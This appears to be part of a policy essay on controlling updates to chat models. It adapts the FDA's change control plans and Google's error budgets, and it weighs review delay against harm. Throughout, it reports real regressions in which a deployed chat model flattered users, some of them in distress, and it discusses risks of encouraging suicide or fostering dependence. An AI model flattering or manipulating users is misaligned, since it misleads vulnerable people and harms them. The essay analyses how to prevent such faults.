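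Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device generally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is slow for software that its makers improve by retraining. In December 2022 Congress therefore provided for predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes as part of its application and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Under the U.S. Code, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA described the plans as fully optional.

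The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan, explain how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The 2024 edition, which the FDA has since replaced, recommended that a plan include a small number of specific changes, each linked to a test with criteria set in advance. The manufacturer would compare every new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version failed the criteria because of the planned change, the manufacturer would record the failure and not introduce the change.

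*Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, adds that a plan should include ways to detect and reverse a failed change. The plan should also consider the cumulative effect of changes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve uses machine learning to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). The manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

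A chat company could write a similar plan. It might allow retraining that uses familiar reward signals and shortens answers by up to 15%, provided that HealthBench scores fall by no more than one point and flattery doesn't increase. The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026 shortened answers by about 12%, which is within the limit, but its HealthBench score fell by 2.2 points, so the company could not have shipped it under this plan.

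Medical device law also has a rule on baselines that is worth copying. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. The predicate must be the version the FDA cleared or approved, not one changed later under the plan. A chat company could likewise compare each update with the last version that passed a full review, so that a series of lightly reviewed changes would not gradually lower the standard.

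The analogy is weakest where behavior is hard to specify. Fibresolve's answer is right or wrong about a known disease, but a conversation about a marriage has no comparable standard. A company can describe how it intends to retrain a chat model without knowing how the model will behave. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI devices for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) listed as an open question how specific the planned changes can be "given the nature of the technology".

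A plan also covers only the changes its writers foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert et al., 2026) makes this criticism of a European proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices. The EU's AI Act already has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition such as "improvements to tone" would have covered HH.

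Changes under a device plan must also stay within the device's intended use. ChatGPT has no such limit, and its uses change. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use it for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier. A plan written before that shift might not have included tests for such conversations. A company that approves its own plan can also rewrite it, whereas the FDA can take legal action when a device manufacturer departs from its plan.

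### Limiting how much can go wrong

Engineers who run large online services control the pace of change in another way. They set a target for the service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), by a Google engineer, gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and so may fail on 1,000 of them. While the service meets its target, the team releases updates as usual. If failures exceed the budget over four weeks, the team stops all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems until the service meets the target again.

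The policy sets in advance when reliability takes priority over new features. Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so pausing them should help. As an early warning, the policy also requires the team to investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget and commit to at least one top-priority action on the cause.

Google Cloud (2018) called a freeze a drastic last resort. It suggested alternatives, such as an explicit agreement to spend more of the team's time on reliability.

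The company could set a quarterly limit on how far a chat model's rate of bad answers may rise above that of a fixed reference version. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and each weekly update adds 0.3 points. The fourth update would exceed the limit, even though each update would probably pass its own test. The team would then stop making optional changes and look for the cause.

Each kind of fault should have its own error budget. In Google's *Example SLO Document*, every objective has a separate budget, and restrictions on releases begin when any one of them runs out. With a single budget for all errors, an improvement in math could offset an increase in flattery. Some faults, such as encouraging suicide, should have a budget of zero, because no reduction in flattery makes up for one such answer.

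Measurement is a bigger problem for chat than for ordinary software. A server can usually record a failed request automatically, whereas someone or something has to judge whether an answer is flattering. Suppose 2% of answers really are, and the limit is 5%. A grader that catches 80% of them but also flags 4% of the others would report

0.8 × 2% + 0.04 × 98% ≈ 5.5%,

and the company would stop its updates because of the grader's mistakes. Even for ordinary software, a target may not reflect what users care about. Google's example document admits that nobody had yet checked whether its numbers matched users' experience.

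If new releases keep breaking a service, a freeze gives it a chance to recover. But a deployed chat model that flatters users will keep doing so during a freeze, so the company also has to repair it or return to a better version.

### Is more review worth the delay?

A defender of fast updates can point out that the April 2025 fault was obvious within three days and gone within about five days. Longer review of every update would have delayed many improvements to prevent one short episode. Some faults will get through anyway, as the brevity instruction did. OpenAI warned that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find problems. Slow review also delays repairs, such as the large cut in factual errors that came with GPT-5.6 Sol.

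But hundreds of millions of people served as the test group without agreeing to it, and some of them were in distress. Nobody has measured how those days affected them. People also noticed the problem quickly in large part because the answers were so absurd. GG's flattery was milder, and Altman did not complain about it until 31 days after that version's release.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let f be the share of updates with a serious fault, c the share of those that extra review would catch, and T the number of days such a fault would otherwise stay live. Each day with it does harm h. The review delays every update by d days, and each day of delay costs the benefit b of a sound update. Extra review is worthwhile if

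f × c × T × h > (1 − f) × d × b.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, review would catch half of those faults, and each would otherwise last five days. A week's delay is then justified only if a day of the fault does at least 25 times as much harm as a day of a sound update does good. The threshold falls to 3.6 times if the review takes one day, or if it takes a week but the fault would otherwise last 35 days.

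A staged rollout raises the threshold again. If it reduces exposure to a tenth, a week of extra review is worthwhile only when the harm ratio is at least about 250. The case for speed is therefore strong when a fault shows up quickly, does modest harm and is easy to reverse. It is weak when users grow dependent on the model, because that problem could pass through every stage before anyone noticed. It is also weak when the model might give bad advice to someone in a psychosis, since a ratio of 250 seems plausible there.

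These calculations support a short, targeted review more than a long one. In April 2025, a one-day test of what the testers had noticed would have delayed the update very little. Even someone who thinks companies review too much could reasonably accept such a short delay.

### Urgent fixes

The company needs a faster path for dangerous faults, which can't wait for Wednesday's decision. That path should allow only a few actions, such as pausing a rollout, switching off a feature, returning to a version that has already passed review, or making a narrow edit to the system prompt. A retrained model shouldn't qualify, because nobody can know its side effects within a few hours. Returning to an earlier version is usually a safer response to a dangerous fault than rushing out a new one.

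An urgent edit to the prompt should still get a shortened review of about an hour, and two people should approve it. For example, if the edit tells the model to stop praising users, the review should test it on a few conversations with someone who is suicidal, because the edit could make the model cold toward them. The edit should expire after three days unless it passes the normal review.

The main risk is that teams will call ordinary changes urgent because the normal path is slow. Under Thurgood's policy, when a problem gets the most urgent label, everyone involved drops all other work. A similar rule would discourage misuse, since a team that claimed an emergency to ship a new writing style would have to stop all its other work.

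### Indicators for the gates

A company can check whether its gates work by keeping a few simple records. The warning levels below are judgments.

| Indicator | How to count it | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions first found by users | Compare the dates of the first user report and the first internal alarm | More than half | It falls if the company loses or ignores complaints |
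| Time to detection | Days from the first user's exposure until the company recognizes the fault | A rising median | It leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Time to repair | Days from detection until the last user is free of the fault | Longer than the time to detection | A partial fix may count as a repair |
| Overridden concerns | List written objections that did not stop a release, and check each after three months | More than a third proved right | Testers may stop writing objections down |
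| Use of the fast path | Share of all changes that teams treat as urgent | More than one in ten | One bad month can produce many real emergencies |

Detecting the problem with HH took three days, and repairing it took another two. Some testers had doubts before the release, so HH would also count as a case where an overridden concern proved right. The company's monitoring found the o4-mini fault. Anthropic credited the people who sent feedback or posted specific examples with making it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

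Overridden concerns need the most careful reading. In the earlier example, a lone objection was right about 31% of the time, so a company that overrides 20 of them in a year should expect about six to prove right. If twelve do, the company is probably giving its testers' objections too little weight. If none do, it may have judged well, or it may not have checked how they turned out.

Serious regressions are rare, so the yearly figures will be small. If users found six of eight regressions first in one year and four of eight in the next, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Planting faults in the blind comparisons would provide more cases, but the company should count those separately, because the people who choose the faults will tend to pick kinds they already know how to find.
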